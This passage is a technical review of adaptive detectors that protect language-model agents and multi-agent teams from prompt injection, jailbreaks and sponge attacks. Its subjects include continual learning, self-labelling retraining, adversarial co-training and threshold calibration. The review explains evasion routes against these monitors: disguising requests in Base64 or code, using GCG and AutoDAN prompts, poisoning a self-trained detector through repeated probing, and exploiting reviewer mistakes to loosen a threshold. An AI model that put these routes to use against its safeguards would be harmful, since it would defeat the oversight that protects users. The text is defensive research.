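All the information the network needs to keep about task A is in the term $\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$. Storing that term exactly would make it safe to delete the old data, but this is impossible for a large network. EWC instead approximates the distribution $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ with a bell curve centred on the parameter values learned on task A, with a separate width for each parameter. The approximation gets worse as the parameters move away from those values, and it ignores interactions between parameters.

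An example with a single parameter $x$ shows the effect. Suppose the old attacks are best detected at $x = 0$ and the new ones at $x = 1$. Let the new-data loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$ and the penalty $Fx^2$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 2$. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$(x-1) + 2Fx = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{1}{1+2F}.$$

The parameter moves only 0.2 of the way to the new optimum when $F = 2$, but about 0.91 of the way when $F = 0.05$. The network therefore learns the new attack mostly through parameters that matter little for detecting the old ones. If detecting the old attacks depends heavily on every parameter, the operator has to give up some accuracy on either the old attacks or the new one.

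With EWC, the digit network learned many versions in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a program on ten Atari games, switching between them. A total score of 10 meant human level or better in every game. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training, but with EWC the program learned to play several games. The program also had a module that recognised the current game and some parameters reserved for each game, so EWC was not the only protection against forgetting.

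### OpenEvoShield's attack-side updater

OpenEvoShield applies EWC to three small classifiers. Each is a graph attention network, a kind of graph neural network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. In every deployment round, classifier $i$ makes predictions $\hat y_i$ and receives the reward

$$r_i = \text{F1}(\hat y_i, \bar y) - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq \text{majority of the others}].$$

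The F1 score compares the predictions with the true labels, $\bar y$. It combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term subtracts $\beta$ if the classifier disagrees with the majority of the other classifiers.

The updater then uses the fast learning rate from the rate controller to make well-rewarded predictions more likely. It clips the updates, which removes the incentive to change a prediction's probability by more than about 20% at a time, and adds an EWC penalty.

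Zhang and colleagues chose the number of classifiers and the strength of the penalty by testing different values. Against prompt injection in the middle phase of their test, one classifier gave a defence success rate of 81.3%, three gave 87.5% and ten gave 87.9%. With three classifiers, a penalty weight of 0.01 lowered the rate to 84.2%, and a weight of 10 lowered it to 82.7%. These drops would be expected if a weak penalty lets the detector forget old attacks and a strong one prevents it from learning new ones.

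The biggest practical problem with the design is that the reward uses true labels. Zhang and colleagues planted the attacks themselves, so they knew which agents were compromised. An operator would need someone to examine conversations in every round, and the classifiers could learn a new attack only after that person recognised it.

The published algorithm trains the classifiers on a round's true labels before it gives a verdict on that round. The paper is inconsistent about whether the verdict uses the updated classifiers or the previous version. If it uses the updated ones, they have already trained on the correct answer, so the reported detection rates may be too high.

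The bonus for agreement can also weaken a classifier's incentive to be right when it alone recognises a new attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that F1 is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the other classifiers are right, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns $-\beta$, a difference of $1+\beta$. If the others are wrong, a right answer earns $1-\beta$ and a wrong one earns 0, a difference of $1-\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the incentive to be right is a third as strong when the others have missed the attack. If $\beta$ is above 1, the classifier gets a higher reward for being wrong too. The paper doesn't give the value of $\beta$ or explain what counts as the majority when there are only two other classifiers and they disagree.

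### What the penalty protects

Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep a penalty for each earlier task while the network learns later ones. OpenEvoShield's penalty instead pulls each classifier towards its parameters from the previous round, which slows forgetting but may not stop it.

In the one-parameter example with $F = 2$, a penalty centred on the original value of 0 holds the parameter at 0.2 for as long as the new data stay the same. If the centre moves to the latest value after every round, the parameter moves a fifth of the remaining distance to the new optimum in each round. After ten rounds, it has moved $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, of the way.

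This calculation assumes that each round's training finds the best compromise. If the updater takes only one step per round, as the printed formula suggests, the penalty has almost no effect. At the ordinary learning rate of 0.001 and with $F = 2$, it would undo only 0.4% of the previous round's change. The software probably takes several steps, because clipping would have no effect if it took only one. Removing the penalty also made results worse in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the penalty evidently had some effect.

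The Fisher estimates may cause more forgetting because, according to the paper's appendix, OpenEvoShield renews them every ten rounds from the most recent data. Suppose a parameter matters for one kind of prompt injection and little else. If nobody has used that injection lately, the new estimate might fall from 2 to 0.05, and the parameter could then move 91% of the way to a new optimum in one round of training instead of 20%. An attacker could return to an old method after training had stopped protecting the parameters used to detect it. However, the main text describes Fisher information as estimated "incrementally from previous rounds", so older estimates may keep some influence.

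The classifiers are less likely to forget attacks that still appear regularly, because they continue to train on them. An operator could check for forgetting by saving labelled examples of every known attack and testing the classifiers on them after each update. Zhang and colleagues don't report how detection varied with the time since an attack last appeared.

### A new tool attack in round 45

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the updater with a team of four agents arranged in a tree. In deployment round 45, an attacker starts using an undocumented tool feature that was absent from the classifiers' training data. The rate controller more than triples the attack-side learning rate, and the defence recovers within five rounds.

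| Round | Attack-side learning rate | Defence success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.0010 | 88.5% |
| 45 | 0.0032 | 86.7% |
| 46 | 0.0028 | 86.2% |
| 47 | 0.0021 | 87.0% |
| 48 | 0.0015 | 87.8% |
| 49 | 0.0012 | 88.2% |
| 50 | 0.0010 | 88.5% |

Over the same rounds, a version of INFA-GUARD with EWC and a constant learning rate lost 3.8 percentage points and didn't recover. The comparison supports raising the learning rate when a new attack appears, but INFA-GUARD also differs from OpenEvoShield in other ways.

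The fall of 2.3 points is small, and the paper doesn't give the number of tasks per round. With 1,000 tasks, chance would typically move each figure by about one point. The defence success rate also includes cases where the agents resist an attack the detector missed. The share of new attacks that the classifiers caught before and after retraining would be better evidence of learning. Zhang and colleagues write that the classifiers got no worse at recognising earlier tool attacks, but they give no figures.

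### Retraining on the detector's own labels

An operator without true labels can have the detector label new data, then retrain it on those labels. The best long-term evidence for this approach comes from *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a language model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compiles about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Each jailbreak combines a reusable text, such as instructions to play a character without rules, with a harmful request.

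The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and 900 of the jailbreaks come from websites and online forums. Piet and colleagues built the other 3,000 by combining harmful requests with 76 jailbreak texts from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a site where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, they drew ten texts at random, favouring either those with many votes or those gaining votes quickly. The dates therefore reflect how the popularity of jailbreaks changed, but most of the jailbreak prompts are not records of attacks on those days.

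Piet and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to detect jailbreaks, using the first month of data with human labels. Without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week on all the data so far, with new prompts labelled either by humans or by the previous week's detector.

| Method | Jailbreaks caught at 1% FPR | Jailbreaks caught at 0.1% FPR |
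|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Piet and colleagues found that a detector's own labels worked as well as human labels for retraining it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining cut missed jailbreaks from 42 to 3 per thousand. In the last month of data, the detector without retraining caught 94.5% of jailbreaks, while the self-trained one caught 99.7%, even when it was retrained only monthly.

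They attribute the success to jailbreaks changing slowly. A new jailbreak often shares wording with an older one, so the detector can recognise it by the familiar part, label it correctly and learn the unfamiliar part. The detector can then recognise a later jailbreak even if it shares only the newer wording. The data probably made this easier, because three-quarters of the jailbreaks came from only 76 texts, some of which appeared repeatedly.

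### When self-labelling fails

Piet and colleagues also tried versions of the method that used fewer resources. These still worked well with human labels, but not with the detector's own labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught. The figures are comparable only within a row because the set-ups and false positive rates differ between rows.

| Set-up | FPR | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
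|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One month of initial data, retraining only on the most uncertain half | 1% | 98.0% | 97.8% | not reported |
| One month of initial data, most of the model frozen | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

Too little initial data produces a poor first detector, whose mistakes then enter the training data. Waiting longer between updates gives attacks more time to change into forms the detector doesn't recognise. Retraining only on uncertain prompts probably fails because those are the prompts the detector is most likely to mislabel. In two of the rows, the self-trained detector did slightly worse than one that was never retrained. Those differences could be due to chance, because Piet and colleagues ran these versions only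 once, and the result without retraining varied by about two points in their main experiment. The larger gaps between the detector's own labels and human labels are more convincing.

An abrupt change would be more dangerous. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on jailbreaks from GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods that search for text that gets past a model's safety training. It caught only 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. If such prompts had arrived during an ordinary week, about nine in ten would have entered the next training set labelled "harmless". They didn't retrain the detector on these mistakes, but retraining would probably have made it even less likely to catch similar prompts.

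They also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. An attacker who knew about it could try prompts until one got through, and each success would train the detector to treat such prompts as harmless. The attackers in Jain and colleagues' benchmark changed their approach within 15 attempts, much too fast for weekly updates to keep up.

The method also assumes that the correct label for a prompt never changes. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, but less so for a team of agents. A message asking a colleague to export the customer table might be a sign of attack in March but routine in April, after the operator has given the team a reporting task. A detector that keeps its March labels would then train on the wrong label. Piet and colleagues studied single prompts written by people, without agents or shared memory, so their 99.7% is not an estimate of how well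 self-labelling would work on a communication graph.

### Replaying old data and training small adapters

Piet and colleagues' detector is unlikely to forget old attacks because it trains on all the old prompts along with the new ones, a method called *replay*. In the one-parameter example, replay uses the actual error on the old attacks instead of EWC's approximation, $Fx^2$, so its measure of that error stays accurate however far the parameter moves.

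Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for learning many tasks because the stored data grow with the number of tasks. Text takes up little space, but retraining on all of it requires more computation with each update. If every week brings the same amount of data and the operator retrains on everything each week, a year of updates processes 1,378 weeks' worth of data, compared with 52 if each update used only new data. Keeping a limited number of examples of each known attack would require less training and still keep the detector from forgetting rare attacks. However, stored conversations may contain private information, and any wrong label in the store affects every later update.

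Another way to limit damage is to leave the original model unchanged and train a small *adapter* alongside it. A common type adds the product of two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a large matrix of weights $W$:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it contains only 32,000. Zhang and colleagues used rank-16 adapters to fine-tune the language model that scores normal behaviour, which took about two hours on one graphics processor.

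Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, so an operator can easily undo a bad update. But an adapter can forget earlier attacks when the operator retrains it on new ones, so it still needs replay or a penalty. An adapter also doesn't solve the problem of labels. Piet and colleagues' mostly frozen model also had few trainable parameters, although it wasn't an adapter of this type, and it did very well with human labels but poorly with its own.

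### Updating prompts and databases

A defence that runs on a language model can also learn without changing the model's weights. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues) builds such a defence from four agents. One decides whether a request is safe, another answers safe requests, a third checks the answers, and the last refuses unsafe requests. An optimiser tries different instructions and examples in the agents' prompts and keeps those that work best on labelled data.

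In one test, the agents had to flag questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Optimising the prompts raised the share of these they flagged from 74.0% to 97.9%, while the share of ordinary questions wrongly flagged rose from 5.4% to 8.3%.

Cai and colleagues also tested how quickly the system adapts to new jailbreaks. They chose the 15 methods that worked best against the unprotected model, gave the optimiser five examples of each method in a subset of these, and then tested the system on all 15.

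| Methods shown to the optimiser | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.7% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 73.0% | 10.3% |

Some of what the system learned seems to carry over to methods it hadn't seen. Even if it refused every request that used the five methods it had seen, it must have refused at least 41% of those that used the other ten, assuming all methods count equally. However, the model may have refused some of those requests without any optimisation. After examples of all 15 methods, the system still failed to refuse 27% of the harmful requests. The experiment doesn't test forgetting, because the optimiser received all its examples at once.

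*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) updates a database as well as a prompt. It defends against *sponge attacks*, which waste computing power by making a model produce extremely long answers. It first compares each request with known attacks, then looks for known attack text inside it, and finally asks a language model to judge it. When an attack gets through, *SHIELD* tests parts of the request on an isolated copy of the model until it finds the part responsible, then adds that part to the database. If the attack works in a new way, it also writes a description of the attack and searches for a better prompt.

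The basic system had an F1 score of 80.2% on a mixture of four kinds of sponge attack. Improving the prompt raised the score to 93.0%, and adding the database updates raised it to 99.3%. However, the language model still made 76.4% of the correct detections, and it takes about 1.6 seconds per request, compared with under 0.1 seconds for each earlier step.

A database doesn't suffer from catastrophic forgetting, because adding an entry leaves the old ones unchanged. But Sivaroopan and colleagues acknowledge that their database can grow without limit and that its similarity threshold is fixed. Rewriting a prompt may remove the sentence that caught an old attack. SHIELD reduces this risk by testing each candidate prompt on the whole updated set of attacks, which is a form of replay.

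Sponge attacks can also be labelled automatically, because an extremely long answer is easy to measure. An agent that has persuaded other agents to choose the wrong answer leaves no such sign, so SHIELD's automatic updates would be much harder to reproduce for the attacks in the five-agent example. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) extends the idea to agents that use tools. Its method looks for the cause in runs where the defence failed and revises the software around the model, but it too must first identify those runs.

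### Training attackers and defenders together

Developers can also generate new attacks before real attackers use them, by training one model to attack and another to resist so that each adapts to the other. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to image generators trained against a second network that is trained to spot their fakes. Most of this work concerns defending single models rather than multi-agent systems. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, trains an attacking model against a separate defending model over several turns of conversation.

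Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to teams of three agents in *AdvEvo-MARL*. They first trained the attackers on about 4,000 examples of known jailbreak techniques, then trained attackers and defenders together. An attacker earned a reward when the team's final answer was harmful. Defenders earned rewards for safe answers and for completing their tasks. Safety counted for more in the first half of training, and task completion counted for more in the second.

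The table shows results for agents with 7 billion parameters working on programming problems while an attacker tampered with the user's instructions. ASR here is the share of cases in which the *team* produced a harmful answer, whereas the work on G-Safeguard measured ASR at the level of individual agents. The "inspector" is a separate agent that checks and corrects messages.

| Arrangement of the team | No defence | Inspector | Trained with attackers |
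|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 22.3% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Tree | 29.1% | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Fully connected | 34.9% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Training with attackers worked much better than no defence and didn't require an extra monitor. Its advantage over the inspector is less certain. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test of about 175 problems, and with so few, the differences in the chain and the fully connected team could easily be due to chance. In the fully connected team, 40.5% of the trained agents still produced something unsafe along the way, about the same as with the inspector.

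Pan and colleagues also trained defenders against a fixed collection of attacks. Compared with these defenders, those trained against evolving attackers reduced the attack success rate by 12% when the test attack altered an agent's personality, but only slightly for the other two kinds of attack. All the tests used published attack methods, so they don't show how the defenders would cope with an attacker who kept adapting to them.

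*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind G-Safeguard) did test the final defender against the final attacker, but only with a single agent. The attacker writes whole tasks, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results the tools return. The defender earns one reward for staying safe and another for completing the legitimate part of the task, which discourages it from refusing everything.

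On one safety benchmark, attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the original model, 31.0% after training against a fixed attacker and 17.8% after training against an evolving one. Training against the evolving attacker also gave more weight to tasks on which the defender's results varied, since the defender learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails. Without that weighting, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, so about 8 of the 13 percentage points of improvement over fixed-attacker training came from letting the attacker evolve.

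A defender trained this way could forget early attacks as its opponent adopts new ones. To compare progress on both sides, the researchers saved attackers and defenders from several stages of training and tested them against one another. Later defenders did better against every attacker, including the earliest, which is good evidence that they hadn't forgotten the old attacks. But even the final defender was far from secure, as the final attacker succeeded against it 49.8% of the time, compared with 92.6% against the original model. The attacker also became more effective against models it hadn't trained with, such as GPT-5, where its success rate rose from 12.3% to 22.5%.

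Both projects train the agents rather than updating a separate detector after launch. However, an operator could run such an attacker against a copy of the live team to train a detector. Every attack would then have the true label that OpenEvoShield's updater needs and a live system lacks. The copy would need the team's current tools and memory, or the detector might learn to distinguish attacks from how the honest agents used to behave. Using several attacking models, as Jain and colleagues did, would probably cover more kinds of attack.

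## How can a detector flag a kind of attack it has never seen?

An operator can retrain a detector on a new kind of attack only after noticing it. An ordinary classifier does little to help the operator notice, because it assigns every case to one of the classes in its training data. If those classes are prompt injection, tool exploitation and memory poisoning, a new attack gets one of those three labels. To flag it as new, the detector needs an extra verdict, "unknown", and a rule for when to use it.

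### The energy score

Before a classifier calculates probabilities, it produces one number for each class, which is higher the better that class fits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine these outputs into an *energy score*:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{f_c(x)},$$

where $f_c(x)$ is the output for class $c$ and $C$ is the number of classes. The largest output dominates the sum, so the energy is low when at least one class fits well. Outputs of (9, 1, 0) give an energy of about −9.0, and outputs of (1, 1, 1) give about −2.1. If the detector calls everything above −5 unknown, only the second case is unknown.

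The formula comes from statistical physics, where a state with energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. Liu and colleagues treat $-f_c(x)$ as the energy of pairing the input $x$ with class $c$. The probability of class $c$ is then

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{e^{-E(x)}},$$

which is the softmax formula that most classifiers already use. The energy is the negative logarithm of a sum that the classifier calculates anyway, so an operator can add the score to an existing classifier without retraining it.

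An older method flags an input as unknown when its highest class probability is low. But softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between outputs, so lowering each of the outputs (9, 1, 0) by five, to (4, −4, −5), leaves the probability of the first class at 99.95%. The energy rises from −9.0 to −4.0, so a threshold of −5 separates the two. Liu and colleagues found a real case in a classifier trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. Its confidence was almost 100% for a familiar picture and 99% for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

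They argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the output for the correct class. Training tends to do this but doesn't guarantee it, because the loss depends only on differences between outputs. A classifier could add 5 to every output for some inputs without changing the loss, which would lower the energy of those inputs by 5.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones. Liu and colleagues call this the false positive rate, but for a security detector it corresponds to the share of missed attacks.

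| Method | Classifier with 10 classes | Classifier with 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| Energy score | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Energy score after extra training | 3.3% | 47.6% |

The energy score beat the highest probability in both cases, but without extra training it still missed almost three-quarters of the unfamiliar images when there were 100 classes. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) found a similar advantage over softmax on text requests that a dialogue system had not been built to handle.

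### Training a gap between known and unknown

The extra training in the last row of the table uses a *margin loss*, which pushes the energies of known and unknown examples apart:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\max(0,\,E-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unknown}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E)^2\big].$$

The first term penalises known examples with energies above $m_{\text{in}}$, and the second penalises unknown examples with energies below $m_{\text{out}}$. The loss creates a gap only if $m_{\text{in}}$ is lower than $m_{\text{out}}$. For example, with $m_{\text{in}}=-8$ and $m_{\text{out}}=-3$, an energy of −6 gives a known example a penalty of 4 and an unknown one a penalty of 9, so training lowers the known example's energy and raises the unknown one's.

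OpenEvoShield uses this loss, but Zhang and colleagues print margins of 25 for known attacks and −25 for unknown ones. With those values, the first term is zero for every energy up to 25 and the second is zero for every energy from −25 upwards. Both terms are therefore zero between −25 and 25, and the classifier would learn nothing from examples in that range. The two numbers are probably swapped, because the main text states that $m_{\text{in}}$ must be the lower value. Liu and colleagues' paper seems to contain the same error, since it lists candidate values from −3 to −7 for familiar images and from −15 to −27 for unfamiliar ones, although its formula requires the opposite order.

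The loss also needs examples of the unknown. Liu and colleagues used a huge collection of web images, after removing those that also appeared in the familiar sets. Developers of attack detectors can't collect attacks that nobody has invented yet, so they have to train on substitutes. Zhang and colleagues don't explain what they used. A detector trained this way will probably do best on new attacks that resemble its substitutes.

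### A threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal calibration* chooses a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose an operator computes anomaly scores for 99 honest conversations not used in training, and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest score. If a new honest conversation comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains that this reasoning works for any scoring method, however poor. It requires only that the old and new data are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their probabilities.

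The guarantee covers only the kind of case in the calibration set. A threshold calibrated on honest conversations limits false alarms, and one calibrated on known attacks limits how many known attacks the detector labels "unknown". Neither threshold limits how many new attacks the detector misses.

Benign drift breaks the exchangeability assumption, so false alarms at the old threshold can become more frequent, as in the earlier bell-curve example. Zhang and colleagues calibrated OpenEvoShield's energy threshold on data from the stable first phase of their test and describe no later recalibration, so the formal guarantee no longer held once the drift began.

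### Adjusting the threshold after launch

Gibbs and Candès proposed a correction that works without knowing how the data change. Let $\alpha$ be the false alarm rate the operator wants and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the current threshold. After each honest conversation, the operator updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, a false alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. Each honest conversation that passes raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00025. The two balance when there is one false alarm for every 19 passes, which is a rate of 5%.

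However the data change, the average false alarm rate over $T$ honest conversations stays within

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

of the target. With the same numbers and $\alpha_1 = 0.05$, this equals $191/T$. After 10,000 conversations, the average is within two percentage points of the target. After 100, the formula guarantees nothing, because it allows an error of more than 100 points. It also covers only the average, so a long quiet period could offset a burst of false alarms.

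Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility. For one stock, a fixed method failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its target. The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which an operator doesn't know beforehand. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that also adapts the step size.

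Knowing $\text{err}_t$ is a harder requirement for a team of agents. A forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but an operator learns that an alarm was false only when somebody investigates it. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), existing methods for hostile data typically assume the true answer arrives at every step. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) relaxes this assumption, showing that a similar guarantee holds if answers arrive up to $D$ rounds late, with the error terms multiplied by $D$. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the method chooses the rounds on which to request an answer, which is closer to a reviewer checking a sample.

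Wrong answers from reviewers do more damage than late ones. In the basic method that *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) describes, a reported error moves the threshold by an amount proportional to $1-\alpha$, and a reported success moves it back by an amount proportional to $\alpha$. With a target error rate $\alpha$ of 5%, one attack that a reviewer mistakes for a false alarm loosens the threshold as much as 19 correct passes tighten it. An attacker whose messages look innocent to a reviewer could use this to make the detector let more attacks through.

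*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) observes that most of this research also adjusts the threshold while treating the underlying model as given. But OpenEvoShield retrains its attack classifiers in every round. If the energy score uses their outputs, each update changes the scores, and the operator would need to rescore the calibration data with the new classifiers before relying on the threshold.

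### OpenEvoShield's open-world detector

The last of OpenEvoShield's four parts looks for anomalies at three scales before it uses the energy score. For agent $i$, the first score is

$$s_{\text{node}}(i) = \lVert h_i - f_{\text{node}}(\{h_j\})\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's representation and $f_{\text{node}}$ predicts it from the representations $h_j$ of its neighbours. An agent that behaves as its neighbours would suggest gets a low score. The second score combines these values over all agents within two links and subtracts what a network would expect for such a group, which could reveal several agents working together. The third is the whole team's squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of normal behaviour.

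The system then takes a weighted average of the three scores for each agent. Combining the scores seems to help, because using only the first one raised the false positive rate from 4.2% to 5.8% in the middle phase of Zhang and colleagues' test. But the team's distance and the weights are the same for every agent, so the third score adds the same amount to each agent's total. It can push a whole team over a threshold, for example after all five agents receive a new tool, but it can't help identify which agent is responsible.

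The energy score comes last. Its classes are the known kinds of *attack*, with no class for normal behaviour. The published algorithm names the best-fitting attack if the energy is below −15 and otherwise returns "unknown", so it can't label a conversation as normal. An ordinary honest conversation shouldn't fit any known attack, so its energy should be high and its label "unknown". But the paper reports low false positive rates, so the software can't be flagging all such conversations as attacks. Presumably it first checks whether the combined anomaly score is high and uses the energy only to name the attack, but the paper describes no such step and gives no threshold for the combined score.

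In the five-agent case from the first section, the conversation had an energy of −8.2, so the system labelled the attacker, A3, "unknown". It labelled A4, the honest agent that A3 had swayed, "infected" because A4's first score was 1.74. The energy is measured for the whole conversation, so some other part of the system must have picked out A3.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

Suppose a detector has three outputs, one for each kind of known attack. A familiar prompt injection produces outputs of (9, 1, 0) and an energy of −9.0. A completely new attack produces (1, 1, 1) and an energy of −2.1. An honest agent using a database tool for the first time could produce the same outputs and energy as the new attack. The score correctly indicates that neither case resembles a known attack, but it doesn't distinguish the hostile case from the harmless one.

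Adding a fourth output for normal behaviour solves part of the problem. An ordinary honest conversation might then produce 9 for normal and 1 for each attack, which gives a low energy and a label of "normal". But the new tool matches the normal behaviour the detector learned no better than it matches the attacks. Its outputs could be (1, 1, 1, 1), with an energy of −2.4, so the detector would still label it "unknown". If an unseen attack gets the same score, changing the threshold can't separate the two.

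The other scores therefore have to supply the evidence of hostility. Comparing an agent with its neighbours has the same weakness as BlindGuard, because it counts against an agent that is the only one to receive the tool. Measuring distance from normal behaviour helps only once the boundary of normal behaviour has moved to include the tool. Both scores still measure unfamiliarity, one relative to the team and the other to recent history. Any other kind of evidence has to come from a source outside the detector, such as a record of authorised changes, or from a test of what the message does.

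In Zhang and colleagues' test, the energy head added relatively few false positives. Removing it lowered the false positive rate in the middle phase from 4.2% to 3.2%. The effect may have been small because the other scores screened out most harmless new behaviour, or because the simulated drift was mild. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms involved agents with new tools, which would help to decide between these explanations.

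### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard*, a system for screening single prompts, shows both how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs can work and how easily a test can hide this problem. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) worked with a toll road operator whose customer service assistant runs on a language model. They first tested Llama Guard, a widely used model that screens prompts for harmful requests. They took 100 harmful requests in plain English and disguised each in three ways.

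| Form of the request | Share that Llama Guard caught |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| Split into pieces for the model to join (SmartGPT) | 50% |
| Hidden in program code (Code Chameleon) | 20% |
| Encoded as a string of letters and digits (Base64) | 12% |

The requests are the same in every row, so the disguise accounts for the drop. The figures measure only whether Llama Guard flagged a request. The test didn't check whether the assistant could decode the disguised requests, and any it can't decode do no harm.

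AdaptiveGuard is built on GPT-2, a small, old language model that Yang and colleagues trained to classify short English prompts as safe or unsafe. They added the margin loss, using about 17,000 jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar prompts. For each new prompt, the system averages the model's internal representation and measures its Mahalanobis distance from the typical safe prompt and from the typical unsafe one. It flags the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that 99% of the training prompts fell below it.

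The test used 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten methods, and 954 ordinary prompts. The system caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. The "96% accuracy" in the paper's summary is the F1 score, which combines these two figures. Together they imply that about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, set off an alarm. A threshold at the 99th percentile should have flagged only 1%, but Yang and colleagues calculated it from the model's training data, and a conformal threshold requires data held out of training. Mahalanobis distance did better than the energy score, even though the margin loss had trained the model to separate energies.

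More seriously, every unfamiliar prompt in the test was an attack. The ordinary prompts came from the same collection as the training data, so the detector was never tested on a harmless prompt of a new kind. One of the ten attacks translates a harmful request into Zulu, but a harmless question in Zulu about a toll invoice would presumably look just as unfamiliar. The results therefore show that the system can notice unusual prompts, but not that it can tell which of them are attacks.

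When AdaptiveGuard finds an unfamiliar prompt, it trains a small adapter on it. Yang and colleagues fed in the prompts from each attack one at a time and tested the system on 50 other prompts made with the same method. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard with the same kind of adapter. The range was 2 to 38 updates. Attacks that wrap every request in the same text were the quickest to learn, while attacks using Base64 or Zulu took longer.

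They also trained one copy on all ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test prompt. They appear to have tested it on each attack while it was learning that attack, so the result doesn't show that it still recognised the first attack after learning the tenth.

To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues tested the updated AdaptiveGuard on the 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe and 314 safe. Its F1 score stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for the best Llama Guard. A guard that called every prompt unsafe would also score about 80%, if unsafe prompts count as the positive class, because it would catch all 640 and be right in 67% of its alarms. AdaptiveGuard evidently kept some ability to recognise safe prompts, but we can't tell from F1 alone how many of them it blocked. When they retrained the whole model instead of an adapter, it caught every jailbreak, but its F1 on the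 ordinary prompts was also 80%, so it may have been calling nearly everything unsafe.

### Testing what a prompt causes

Instead of asking whether a prompt looks unusual, a detector can test what the prompt does. Piet and colleagues built such a test, *active monitoring*, to complement the jailbreak detector that retrains on its own labels. It exploits the fact that a reusable jailbreak should make a model answer many different harmful requests, whatever the jailbreak looks like. The test has three steps:

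1. A moderation tool checks the model's response to the original prompt. If the response is harmless, the test ends, which keeps the cost down.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. Piet and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95% for this step.
3. The system inserts ten other harmful requests into the surrounding text, each for a different type of harm, and submits them to a small model that normally refuses them. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, the text is a jailbreak.

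Counting types of harm instead of harmful responses prevents a mistake when some long prompts lead the model to ignore the inserted request and answer the original one again. All ten responses are then harmful in the same way, so the count is one rather than ten.

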